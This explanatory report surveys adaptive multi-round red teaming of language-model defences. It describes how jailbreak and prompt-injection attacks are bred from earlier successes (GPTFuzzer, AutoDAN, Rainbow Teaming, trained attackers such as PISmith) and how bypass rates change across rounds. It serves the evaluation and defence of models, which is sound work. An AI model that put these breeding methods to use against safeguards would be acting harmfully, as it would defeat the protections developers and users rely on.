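# Adaptive multi-round red teaming of LLM defences: how attacks are bred from earlier successes and how bypass rates change across rounds

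## What a multi-round red-teaming campaign is

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to US military simulations of the 1960s, in which planners tried to anticipate Soviet threats. Developers of large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since adopted it. *STAR* (2024) uses a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure.

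In a multi-round campaign, testers send a batch of attacks, see which ones succeeded or came close, and use those to make the next batch. Some campaigns run for hundreds of rounds. Testers can calculate the share of attacks that succeeded in each round and plot it against the round number. What the resulting curve means depends on definitions that vary between papers.

### Origins

The idea of breeding attacks comes from software testing. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, tested programs by feeding them random characters, a method now called fuzzing. They tried almost 90 utility programs on seven versions of UNIX and crashed between a quarter and a third of them on each version. They didn't use the strings that caused crashes to create new ones. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a later fuzzer, makes small changes to an input file, tracks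 which parts of the program's code run, and, according to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, keeps any changed file that triggers new behaviour as a starting point for later rounds. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, applied this loop to language models, using prompts instead of files. The program adds changed prompts that draw a forbidden answer to the pool it uses to create new ones, and discards the rest.

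*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) had human testers work in rounds, adapting a format that Ruef and colleagues had devised for secure programming and Ettinger and colleagues had brought to language systems. Crowdworkers wrote offensive messages that a detector would pass as safe, the researchers retrained the detector on those messages, and the crowdworkers then attacked the new version. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human attacker with a model that wrote half a million questions. A chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out 18,444 offensive replies. Human red teaming continued, and Anthropic released 38,961 attacks that same year with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

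### Who attacks, and what stands in the way

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, sort attacks by who works against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as fiction so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user by planting text in an email, web page or file that the user's AI assistant will read. The text gets the assistant to do something the user never asked for, such as sending out private data or deleting files.

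Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a guide from a software-security organisation, files jailbreaking under prompt injection and has a separate heading for "direct" injection, which comes from the user. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) insists that jailbreaking and prompt injection are different, and in *Adversarial Machine Learning* he faults the US standards agency NIST for merging them. Titles can therefore mislead. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who tries to talk a chatbot into revealing secrets that its developer stored in its instructions. Under Nasr and colleagues' division, these attacks are jailbreaks because no third party is involved.

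A defence can sit in four places. The simplest is the system prompt, the text that a developer puts in front of every conversation. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model keeps to the task. The second is the model itself, which developers can train to resist attacks they have generated. The third is a filter, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it classes as unsafe. The fourth is ordinary program code around the model. Deep and colleagues tested a rule of this kind that withholds any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the assistant twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the second run issues any of the same commands to outside tools, such as an email program, MELON attributes them to the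 planted text.

Deep and colleagues call their rule "output filtering", which makes it easy to confuse with the filters described above. Those filters are trained models, so clever wording can fool them, as it can any other model. The rule is program code that compares strings, so it gives the same result for the same reply, whatever argument produced that reply.

How quickly an attacker can improve depends on what comes back from the target. Nasr and colleagues describe three levels of access. With full access ("white-box"), the attacker sees everything inside the model and can calculate which change to the input would push the output towards the desired result. With scores only, the attacker sees the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, which helps to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. With outputs only, the attacker sees just the reply, as a customer would. These levels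 are separate from whether the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON, for example, relies on the attacker not knowing the swapped-in task.

Real set-ups do not always fit cleanly into one level. Deep and colleagues give their attacker only outputs, but the program that ranks its attacks compares each reply with the true secrets, so it can confirm when an attack has extracted one. An outsider would have to guess whether a plausible-looking password was real.

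### Rounds, queries, goals and bypasses

In the same experiment, Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells AI security testing, put three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and set a language model to extract them. The forbidden result that attacks try to obtain, here disclosure of the secrets, is called the goal, and a campaign may have many. Each attack sent to the chatbot is a query. In each round, the attacking model writes ten prompts, the chatbot answers them all, and a program scores the replies before the attacking model writes the next ten. The whole series of rounds is a campaign. Theirs ran from 25 to 500 rounds, or 250 to 5,000 queries.

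Other campaigns use rounds of very different sizes. GPTFuzzer sends a single query per iteration, while Dinan and colleagues collected 1,000 messages in each of their human rounds. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG, an attack that needs full access to the model, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to tune one string of 20 tokens (word fragments). A claim that a defence survived a hundred rounds is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many queries each round holds.

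A bypass is an attack that gets past the defence according to a stated test, which can be generous or strict. Deep and colleagues give a reply 0.30 points for each secret it contains, 0.10 for the chatbot's assigned name and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the instructions. Any score above zero counts as a leak, so repeating one harmless sentence of the instructions counts the same in the leak rate as giving away a password. If a reply spells the password out letter by letter, it isn't counted, because the program looks for exact strings.

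Rounds are also easy to confuse with turns. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, so an attack that lasts many turns shows how a model behaves as a conversation grows. A campaign of many rounds shows how far the attacker improves from one batch to the next, even when every attack is a single turn, as in Deep and colleagues' 500-round campaigns. Dinan and colleagues ran three rounds on single messages and then a fourth on messages within a dialogue.

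The main alternative to such a campaign is a fixed list of prompts that worked on some earlier model. A tester sends them to the new defence and reports how many got through, and the list stays the same however the defence responds. Nasr and colleagues think this measures very little, because developers often design a defence with known attacks in mind. They are nearly as critical of tests that use a general-purpose attack program on a small budget, which reacts to the target's replies but isn't tailored to the defence. They define an adaptive attacker as one who changes strategy to suit the particular defence and devotes substantial resources to doing so. Their adaptive attacks on twelve published defences had success rates above 90% against most of them, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

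### What counts as breeding

Breeding is one way to make a campaign adaptive. Testers breed attacks when they build a round's attacks from the successful or best-scoring attacks of earlier rounds. They must choose the parent attacks based on results, and each new attack must keep something of its parent, whether the wording or the general trick. Several common practices are borderline cases.

A tester who sends the same prompt over and over may eventually get a bypass, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If the prompt works 1% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one bypass in n tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 95% at about 300 tries. The attacker looks more successful as the tries add up, but this is persistence rather than breeding, because the attacker has learned nothing and the bypass rate per query is still 1%.

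Perez and colleagues generated half a million questions from one short instruction, without using the results of earlier questions to shape later ones. In the next step, they added five of the old questions to the instruction as examples, drawn with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive and T was 0.1. A question with r = 0.9 was thus e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely to be drawn as one with r = 0.1. The new questions imitated the old successes, so they were bred from them, though for only one generation.

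Refining a single prompt is harder to classify. The tester sends the prompt, reads the refusal, rewrites the prompt and sends it again. If the tester keeps a rewrite only when it scores better, this counts as breeding, even though the current best is the only attack kept. If the tester always continues from the latest attempt, the practice falls outside the definition because attacks aren't selected for their success.

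Experience with fuzzing software suggests that refining a single attack may not achieve much. Some earlier fuzzers kept one test file and evolved it to reach as much of a program's code as possible, but in the tests that AFL++ documents, this had no substantial benefit over blind fuzzing. AFL's method, which keeps every file that triggers new behaviour, reached 2,597 distinct jumps between blocks of code in one test program, against 265 for a blind run of comparable length. The comparison may not hold for language models, because a refusal can soften gradually, which gives someone refining a single prompt more feedback.

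People can also breed attacks in contests, such as the online one that Nasr and colleagues held with more than 500 participants, if they can see and rework each other's winning prompts. But everyone attacks at once, so there is no round-by-round curve unless the organisers impose rounds, as Dinan and colleagues did. Nobody has to record which prompt descends from which, and a rising success rate could come from copying, practice or weaker players dropping out. Automated attacks can also build on human ones. Yu and colleagues started GPTFuzzer's pool with jailbreak templates that people had written and posted online.

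### Fixed and repaired defences

How the bypass rate changes across rounds depends as much on what the defender does between rounds as on the attacker. Deep and colleagues' campaigns use a fixed defence, which stays the same from the first round to the last. Dinan and colleagues used a repaired defence, retraining their detector after every round on all the messages collected so far.

Suppose an attacker finds a framing that works 40 times in 100. If the defence stays the same between rounds, the attacker can fill most of the next round with variants of that framing, and the bypass rate climbs towards 40%, or past it if some variants work better than the original. If the developer instead trains the defence on those 40 successes before the next round, and the repair works, most of the variants fail, the rate drops, and the attacker has to find a different weakness. The same attacker can therefore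 produce a rising or a falling bypass rate, depending on whether the defence is repaired. An incompetent attacker would find no successes to build on and give the developer nothing to repair, so the rate would stay near zero in both cases.

In Dinan and colleagues' experiment, the crowdworkers' average scores fell from round to round, although the workers had not become worse at writing offensive messages. The scores fell partly because the rules made later rounds harder. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original detector and the newest one.

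Yu and colleagues report that a template that worked on one version of ChatGPT failed on an updated version. After they added some text to its beginning, it worked on both. Anyone who tracked the original template across the update, without noting that the model had changed, would have seen it stop working for no apparent reason. When a campaign includes repairs to the defence, each bypass rate should therefore be reported with the version of the defence that was tested.

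## How successful attacks produce the next round

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores each one by how the target responds, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next batch. A tester who works from a fixed list of prompts does only the first two steps.

People, search programs and trained models can all run this loop. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, a participant typed a text, saw the AI assistant's reasoning and tool calls, and learned whether the attack had succeeded. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so participants kept shortening prompts that worked. GCG, the white-box attack, keeps the swaps of word fragments that make the wanted output more likely, then starts again from the altered string. The update step can change a person's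 ideas about the target, a stored list of prompts, or the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of an attacking model.

### Controller, mutator and scorer

Nasr and colleagues used a search program against eight of the twelve defences they tested. The program has three parts. The controller stores earlier attacks and selects which become parents, the mutator writes new attacks from those parents, and the scorer sends the new attacks to the target and turns the response into feedback.

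The controller groups the earlier attacks in its archive by length and diversity and keeps the best attack in each group, so that the archive stays varied. At each step, it passes some of these best attacks and some random ones to the mutator.

The mutator is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its fixed instructions describe the attacker's aim, the tool calls that the attack should trigger and the format of the answer. Only the list of past attempts, with their scores and feedback, changes between rounds. The mutator uses this list to write eight new attacks each round. Each attack takes one query, so the limit of 800 queries allows about 100 rounds.

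Yu and colleagues point out that the random edits fuzzers make to files tend to turn a sentence into nonsense, which is unlikely to get a forbidden answer out of the target model. A language model can write many different variants of one prompt while keeping the text readable.

Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler controller with a single undivided store. The controller with a divided store did better in a few settings, but they doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much, and they had more trouble with the scorer.

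### Why a yes-or-no score is not enough

The simplest scorer records only whether an attack got through. Until one does, every attack scores zero, so the scores give the controller no basis for choosing between parents and don't show whether the mutator's last change helped. Nasr and colleagues say this essentially turns the problem into a random search, which can take a long time. If one fresh attack in a thousand gets through, a campaign that sends ten per round will need about 100 rounds, on average, to get its first successful attack.

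A graded score lets the controller breed from attacks that failed. Suppose one attack draws a flat refusal, while another gets the assistant to start on the forbidden task before it stops. Both failed, but if they score 1 and 6 out of 10, the controller will use the second as a parent. Nasr and colleagues use a separate language model, the critic, to rate attacks on this scale. When the defence includes a filter, they also feed back the filter's confidence that an attack is malicious. A drop from, say, 99% to 70% counts as progress, even if the filter still blocks the attack.

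The mutator also receives the text of the target's response, because a rating of 3 shows that an attack did badly but not why. *EvoFlint* (2026), a system for multi-turn attacks, provides the most feedback. It gives the mutator the parent attack's score and the whole conversation, and the mutator looks for the point where the attack went wrong, such as a suspicious change of topic. *EvoFlint* uses raw transcripts because summaries leave out the wording that shows what happened. It also has the mutator write some child attacks without any feedback, so that the search doesn't focus too narrowly on the latest failure.

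An attacker can raise a graded score without coming closer to a real bypass. When Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack a defence called StruQ, the model learned to repeat a string many times, which scored well but revealed nothing about the defence.

### One round of Deep and colleagues' campaigns

Deep and colleagues gave their attacking model a library of more than 40 strategies in eight categories, such as impersonating someone in authority or presenting the request as a coding task. The model picks strategies at random for the ten attacks in the first round. The five attacks with the highest leak scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, carry over to the next round, along with patterns in the chatbot's responses. From the second round on, the attacking model writes its ten prompts in three ways.

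Some prompts are mutations of high-scoring parents. In one example, the parent presented its request as a coding task and scored 0.10 because the reply contained a fragment of the instructions but none of the secrets. The child kept the coding task, added a reason why the secrets had to be genuine, and scored 0.95. A scorer that recorded only whether a secret leaked would have rated that parent no higher than an attack that was refused outright.

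The attacking model writes other prompts by applying lessons from the chatbot's responses. In the example, the chatbot blocked a direct request for its instructions, but a version that used a different term for them produced a partial leak and scored 0.05. The attacking model kept the new term, changed the task from listing the instructions to comparing them with another text, and scored 0.90. Although the direct request scored zero, it was useful because comparing the refusal with the partial leak showed which term to avoid.

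The remaining prompts use the strategies that the campaign has tried least or not at all, according to a tracker that counts how often each has been used. In the example, an appeal to authority and a request framed as a technical check both scored zero. The attacking model then asked for help with a security task that needed the chatbot's instructions as material, and this scored the maximum of 1.00. These examples show that a child prompt can score far higher than its parent, but they don't show how often this happens, because Deep and colleagues chose them all to illustrate the method.

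One weakness of carrying the top five forward is that it always yields five parents, however bad they are. One defence puts security rules at both ends of the system prompt, and only one of the first 250 attacks on it scored above zero. In at least 24 of those 25 rounds, all ten attacks scored zero, so picking five by score was no better than choosing at random. Any progress in such rounds has to come from the wording of the refusals or from untried strategies.

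A minimum score avoids this problem. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) describes attacks on models that take both images and text. A candidate counts as a success only if a judge finds it both relevant and effective. If a generation has no successes, the program draws the next one from its original seeds. This avoids wasting queries on variants of hopeless attacks, but it also discards any attacks that nearly succeeded.

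### Breeding from wording: AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer

Two systems from 2023 carried the wording of prompts from one round to the next. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It started with a jailbreak prompt written by people and used a language model to reword it many times, which produced the starting population. It scored each prompt by the probability that the target would begin its reply with a set phrase of agreement. This requires access to the target's word probabilities, but it gives a graded score, because the probability can rise from 1% to 4% while the target still refuses nearly every time.

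AutoDAN scores each prompt as S = log P and picks parents with probability proportional to e^S, which equals P. A prompt with P = 4% is therefore four times as likely to become a parent as one with P = 1%. The highest-scoring prompts, a fixed share of the total, pass to the next round unchanged, so the best score cannot fall. The program swaps sentences between the selected parents, and a language model rewords some of the results. AutoDAN also rates individual words by averaging the scores of the prompts that contain them, then replaces words in other prompts with higher-scoring near-synonyms.

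Liu and colleagues added these parts one at a time and attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, with 520 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase.

| Version of the attack | Successes, as a share of 520 requests |
|---|---|
| Human-written prompt, no breeding | 2.3% |
| Genetic algorithm with a plain starting prompt and synonym swaps | 27.3% |
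| The same, starting from the human-written prompt | 41.5% |
| The same, with a language model as mutator | 56.2% |
| The same, with word ratings added | 60.8% |

The better seed and the better mutator each added about 14 percentage points, while the elaborate word ratings added fewer than five. The method did poorly when Llama-2 had a strong system prompt. Liu and colleagues compare this to the vanishing gradient problem in neural network training, where the signal for improvement becomes too weak to follow. Nasr and colleagues also found that word probabilities didn't help their search attack, so they used a critic and written feedback instead. They did use word probabilities to build rewards for their trained attacker.

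Yu and colleagues' GPTFuzzer generates new attack templates from existing ones. A template is a prompt with a gap where a program can insert any forbidden question. In each iteration, GPTFuzzer takes a template from its pool and has ChatGPT write a new scenario in the same style, merge the template with another, add text at the beginning, shorten it, or rephrase it. A small classifier then labels the target model's reply as either a jailbreak or a refusal.

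In one experiment, Yu and colleagues took 46 questions that Llama-2-7B-Chat had refused to answer under all 77 of their human-written templates, and allowed GPTFuzzer 500 queries for each. The program discards failures and stops at the first success, so its pool never grows during a run, and every template that worked was a direct child of a human-written one. The search therefore samples first-generation variants at random and does not build on earlier rounds.

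The choice of starting templates still made a large difference. When GPTFuzzer started from the five templates that had worked on the most other questions, it got answers to all 46 questions, using an average of 22 queries. When it started from the 47 templates that had never worked on any question, it got answers to only 21, using an average of 359 queries. All of these templates had failed on the question being attacked, so a yes-or-no score on that question would have rated them the same. Their record on other questions was a much better guide to which ones would produce successful variants.

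In another experiment, GPTFuzzer tried each new template on 100 questions, scored it by the share answered, and kept it if the share was above zero. The budget of 50,000 queries allowed 500 templates, and successful templates could now produce successful descendants. The 47 seeds that had never worked almost caught up with the top five. Their best descendant got answers to 53 of the 100 questions, compared with 57 for the best descendant of the top five. Yu and colleagues suggest that the large query budget explains this. The graded score may also have helped, because a template that worked on three questions could become the parent of one that worked on ten.

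They also compared rules for choosing parents. One rule, called UCB (for upper confidence bound), picks the template with the highest value of

r̄ + c·√(2 ln N / (n + 1))

where r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n is how often the program has chosen it, N is the number of iterations and c is a constant. After 100 iterations, a template that the program has never chosen gets a bonus of about 3.0c, and one that it has chosen 20 times gets about 0.7c. The program thus favours parents with a good record but keeps returning to neglected ones. With this rule, the best template got answers to 55 of the 100 questions, compared with 37 when the program chose parents at random. Yu and colleagues' own rule, which also reduces the reward for long lines of descent, reached 60. It is meant to stop the program from spending its budget on one family of templates, a danger that *Incremental Speciation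 in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) also sees in selection by a single score.

The mix of mutators mattered about as much as the choice of parents. GPTFuzzer reached 60 with all five mutators, 47 when it could only merge templates, and 23 when it could only shorten them.

Some attack programs are described in evolutionary terms but don't build new attacks from successful ones. *Open, Closed and Broken*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a method "inspired" by genetic algorithms. The program makes up to 50 random edits to a forbidden question, such as adding a stock phrase or repeating a keyword, before sending it to the target, and the target's responses don't affect which edits it keeps. For one keyword, 90 of 100 variants still got past one commercial model, though only 5 of 100 did for another keyword. A high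 bypass rate is therefore not evidence that an attacker has learned from earlier rounds.

### Breeding from strategies and whole programs

Yu and colleagues concede that their templates often share expressions and structures with the human-written seeds, which makes it hard to find new kinds of attack. Later systems such as *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) pass on strategies, which are more general than wording. *AutoDAN-Turbo* keeps a library of the strategies it has discovered and combines them in new attacks. Building the library takes many exchanges between several language models, but testers can save it and reuse it in another campaign.

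In EvoFlint, a parent is a conversation plan divided into phases. The program can combine phases from two plans and adjust the transitions between them, which would be difficult with two blocks of finished text. It can also create a new plan from only a risk category. *EvoFlint* describes this as how new ideas enter the population, since mutation and merging only produce variants of existing plans. Deep and colleagues' untried strategies also introduce new ideas, but they come from a library that existed before the campaign began.

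*RedDarwin* (2026) breeds attack programs, starting from known jailbreak methods written as executable procedures. A mutation can change how a procedure builds its prompts, searches, or handles the target's replies. *RedDarwin* keeps new procedures that do well enough against the target models. *AgenticRed* (2026) breeds designs for entire red-teaming systems, which may contain several cooperating models, and scores each design by the share of its attacks that succeed. To save money, it first tests each candidate on a small set of goals, then fully tests and archives only the best design of each generation.

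The meaning of a bypass rate also depends on what the attacker passes on. In Deep and colleagues' campaigns, the rate is the share of a round's ten prompts that leaked something. In AgenticRed, each candidate in a generation is a system that sends many prompts, and its score is its own bypass rate. The archive admits only the winner of each generation, so a curve drawn from it leaves out the losing designs and will look better than one that counts every attack. Because the winner is picked on a small set of goals, its score on them is partly luck, which is a good reason to run the full test afterwards.

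### Training the attacker

A third option is to update the attacking model's weights after each round, so that it becomes more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. Nasr and colleagues did this with a model that had no safety training, and gave it the methodology section of the paper that described the defence. In each session the model made five attempts in a row, and it saw the target's reply and its own score after each, so it could build on earlier attempts. The best of the five counted as the result. Each update followed 32 separate sessions on the same task.

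They used a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attack with others in the same group. If attack i receives reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group has ten attacks, and the reward is 1 for a bypass and 0 otherwise. If one attack gets through, r̄ is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, so the success has an advantage of 3 and each failure has −1/3. If all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. At a bypass rate of 1%, about 90% of groups will end that way.

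Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, ran into this problem when they trained attackers against strong prompt-injection defences. They also describe a second problem, in which the attacker copies the few prompts that happened to succeed, its outputs become more similar, and it stops finding anything new. The average reward under ordinary GRPO stayed near zero against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injections.

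Yin and colleagues kept the yes-or-no reward but changed how the attacker learns from it. When the attacker's output fell below a set level of variety, the training added a reward for variety, which was larger when successes were rare. They also multiplied the advantage of each success by a factor that grew as successes became rarer, up to about five. With both changes, the average reward against the same model rose steadily.

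*Learning to Inject* (2026) instead changes the reward, which combines whether the attack worked, whether the assistant still completed the user's task, and how the attack compares with the best one so far. When a new attack earns a higher reward, later attacks are compared with it. This comparison can distinguish between two failed attacks, much as the critic does in Nasr and colleagues' search program. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes an attacker that also receives the text of its best attempt so far on each example, so it keeps both the wording and the weights from earlier training.

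Attackers take a lot of compute to train but little to reuse. Yin and colleagues trained theirs on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and then tested it on 13 benchmarks, whereas older search programs start over for every new task. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on a defence, trains a separate PISmith attacker against each defence it compares, then freezes the attacker and has it write ten attacks for each test example. Because all the learning happens before the test, the bypass rate describes the finished attacker. Readers need the training record to see how the rate rose from round to round and whether the attacker was still improving when training stopped.

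### What breeding does to the bypass rate

A small model, made up for this report and not drawn from any source, shows how these choices affect the curve. Suppose that a share f of each round consists of children of earlier bypasses, and the rest are fresh attacks. Children succeed at rate h and fresh attacks at rate p. The bypass rate of the round is then

f·h + (1 − f)·p

With f = 0.8, h = 0.5 and p = 0.05, this comes to 0.40 + 0.01, or 41%. The first round has no parents, so its rate is 5%. Once there are bypasses to breed from, the rate jumps to 41% and stays there, because nothing in the formula changes between rounds. A single useful discovery is enough to produce this curve, even if the attacker never improves on it.

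The jump may come late. If a round has ten attacks and each has a 5% chance of success, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the first round produces no bypass. The wait for a bypass gets longer as each attack's chance of success falls. It is much longer for an attacker who sees only a yes-or-no score and so cannot use near misses.

Breeding helps only if h is greater than p. In the example, each additional tenth of the round given to breeding adds 4.5 percentage points to the bypass rate. Giving the whole round to breeding would raise it to 50%, but with no fresh attacks, the campaign would depend entirely on the parents it already had.

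The rate keeps rising only if h rises, and selection can raise h if some parents have more successful children than others. Suppose half of the first parents have children that succeed 70% of the time, and the other half have children that succeed 30% of the time. The average is 50%, as before. Now suppose the successful children become the next parents and each family keeps its success rate. (The calculation leaves out the few fresh attacks that succeed, because they make little difference.) The more successful family then supplies 70% of the parents for the third round and 84% for the fourth.

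| Round | Bypass rate if h stays at 0.5 | Bypass rate if selection favours the better family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 41% | 47% |
| 4 | 41% | 52% |
| 5 | 41% | 55% |
| Limit | 41% | 57% |

Selection alone cannot raise the bypass rate above 57%, because by then nearly all the parent attacks belong to the better family. The rate can rise further only if a child attack outperforms its own family, or if the fresh attacks, which make up a fifth of each round, produce a better family.

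## How a campaign keeps its attacks varied

In the last example, selection raised the bypass rate by letting one family of attacks crowd out another. If this goes on, the campaign fills up with near copies of a single attack. Researchers in evolutionary computing call this premature convergence, because the search narrows to one solution before it has tested the alternatives enough.

A campaign can lose its variety within three rounds. Suppose that each round has twelve attacks, scored from 1 to 10, and that the tester keeps the best three and has the mutator write four children of each. The first round has three attacks of each of four types. Two role plays score 6 and 5, a coding task scores 4, and nothing else scores above 3. Suppose also that every child gets the same score as its parent.

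| Type of attack | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Coding task | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Translation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Appeal to authority | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All twelve attacks in the third round descend from the role play that scored 6. The average score has risen from at most 3.5 to 5 and then to 6, so the tester sees steady progress. A few rewordings might have raised one of the translation attacks from 3 to 9, but the tester won't find out unless the mutator happens to produce translation attacks again. A developer who uses the campaign's results to repair the defence will learn only about role play. Yin and colleagues' trained attackers had the same problem when they copied their first few successes.

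### Grids and islands

MAP-Elites, a search method that Mouret and Clune published in 2015, makes attacks compete only with others of the same kind. The tester chooses some attributes, divides each into categories, and makes a grid with one cell for every combination. The program picks a parent attack at random from the grid, mutates it to produce a child, scores the child and works out which cell it belongs in. The program puts the child in that cell if the cell is empty or if the child scores higher than the attack already there.

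If the archive in the example had one cell for each attack type, the best translation attack would stay in it until a better translation attack replaced it. It would also be as likely to become a parent as the best role-play attack. However, three quarters of the parents would then come from types that currently score worse.

A campaign can also run several separate populations, or "islands", which breed from their own members and occasionally exchange a few attacks. The tester doesn't have to decide in advance which attributes matter, but two islands can still arrive at the same attack, and frequent exchanges make this more likely.

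### Rainbow Teaming and RainbowPlus

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of search to attacks on language models. Its grid crosses ten categories of harm with ten styles of attack, for 100 cells. Unlike the original MAP-Elites, the program chooses a cell before it writes the attack, and it is more likely to choose cells whose current attacks are weak. The mutator then takes a parent attack from elsewhere in the grid and rewrites it twice, once for the new category and once for the new style.

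A judge model then compares the target's replies to the new attack and to the one already in the cell, and the search keeps whichever attack drew the more harmful reply. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons to scores because once an attack reaches the top of a fixed scale, no later attack can beat it.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, with GPT-4 judging the replies. These rates cover only the attacks left in the grid at the end, not all the attacks sent along the way.

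Moving attacks between cells seems important. An attack that works for planning a crime may need only small changes to work for hacking. The program did worse when it wrote every attack from scratch, and also when it mutated attacks only within their own cell. When Samvelyan and colleagues used the program to search for trivia questions that the target would answer wrongly, it filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% when it wrote every question from scratch.

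The Rainbow Teaming paper compares its method with PAIR, which refines prompts for one goal at a time, on 100 goals from a public benchmark. Both methods used the same mutator, and each prompt had four tries. According to the classifier Llama Guard, Rainbow Teaming found bypasses for 41 goals with 1,000 prompts, and PAIR found them for 11 with 2,000. Rainbow Teaming still ranked first under the benchmark's own classifier, which accepted bypasses for only seven of its goals and one of PAIR's.

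When each cell holds only one attack, a good attack is lost as soon as a better one arrives. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number. A judge estimates the probability that the reply to each attack is unsafe, and the program keeps every attack that scores above 0.6. Against Ministral-8B, the archive grew to 10,418 distinct attacks, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Much of this difference follows from the design, since Rainbow Teaming's grid of 100 cells can hold at most 100 attacks.

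The larger archive also makes the grid less effective at keeping attacks varied. RainbowPlus draws parents uniformly from all stored attacks, so a cell with 500 attacks is 500 times as likely to supply a parent as a cell with one. It still chooses the destination cell at random, which keeps the children spread out, but a growing share of them may descend from the same crowded cells.

Dang and colleagues ran RainbowPlus and Rainbow Teaming for 1,000 iterations each. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, starting from one public set of harmful questions, 71% of RainbowPlus's attacks worked, compared with 36% of Rainbow Teaming's. When they took only the highest-scoring attack from each archive cell, RainbowPlus reached 89%. This selection therefore raised the rate by 18 percentage points, about half the 35-point difference between the methods. RainbowPlus may also have used more queries, because it runs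 its mutator 20 times per iteration, whereas Rainbow Teaming's original design produces one new attack.

Rainbow Teaming's 36% is also far below the 92% that its developers reported against other Llama models. Dang and colleagues used half as many iterations, different judges and a mutator with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

### Learning where to search

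A grid gives every cell a share of the effort, even cells where no attack succeeds. Some programs instead use earlier results to choose where to search next, while still trying options they have tested little. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler can exploit what he knows by playing the best machine so far, or explore by trying another. Yu and colleagues' UCB rule is one way to balance the two. A contextual bandit also uses a description of each option, so a result for one option changes the estimates for similar ones.

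Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, built a contextual bandit at Capital One. They started from WildTeaming, a system that picks a harmful request and one or more jailbreak tactics at random and has a language model turn them into an attack. WildTeaming's collection from the internet has about 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics, or more than 670 million possible pairs.

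For each attack, the program draws 500 random pairs. A small neural network predicts how likely each pair is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is. The program then gives each pair a random score

r̂ ~ N(μ, σ²)

drawn from a normal distribution with the prediction μ as its mean and the uncertainty σ as its standard deviation. It uses the pair with the highest score and updates the network with the result. Suppose one pair has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.05, while another has μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.2. The second pair will get the higher score about one time in six, so the program continues to explore it. If both uncertainties were a tenth as large, it would almost never do so. The program also bars any pair that has already produced a bypass, which forces it to look for others.

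Zymet and colleagues compared random choice with two settings of the bandit, one that favours exploring and one that favours exploiting. Each sent 10,000 attacks to Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

| | Random choice | Exploring | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different goals among the bypasses | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among the bypasses | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
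| Average similarity between successful attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The exploiting bandit found nearly three times as many bypasses as the exploring one, but for fewer goals. It averaged more than four bypasses per goal reached, compared with about 1.2 for the exploring bandit. The exploring bandit is the better choice for learning how many kinds of request the model will answer, despite its lower bypass rate.

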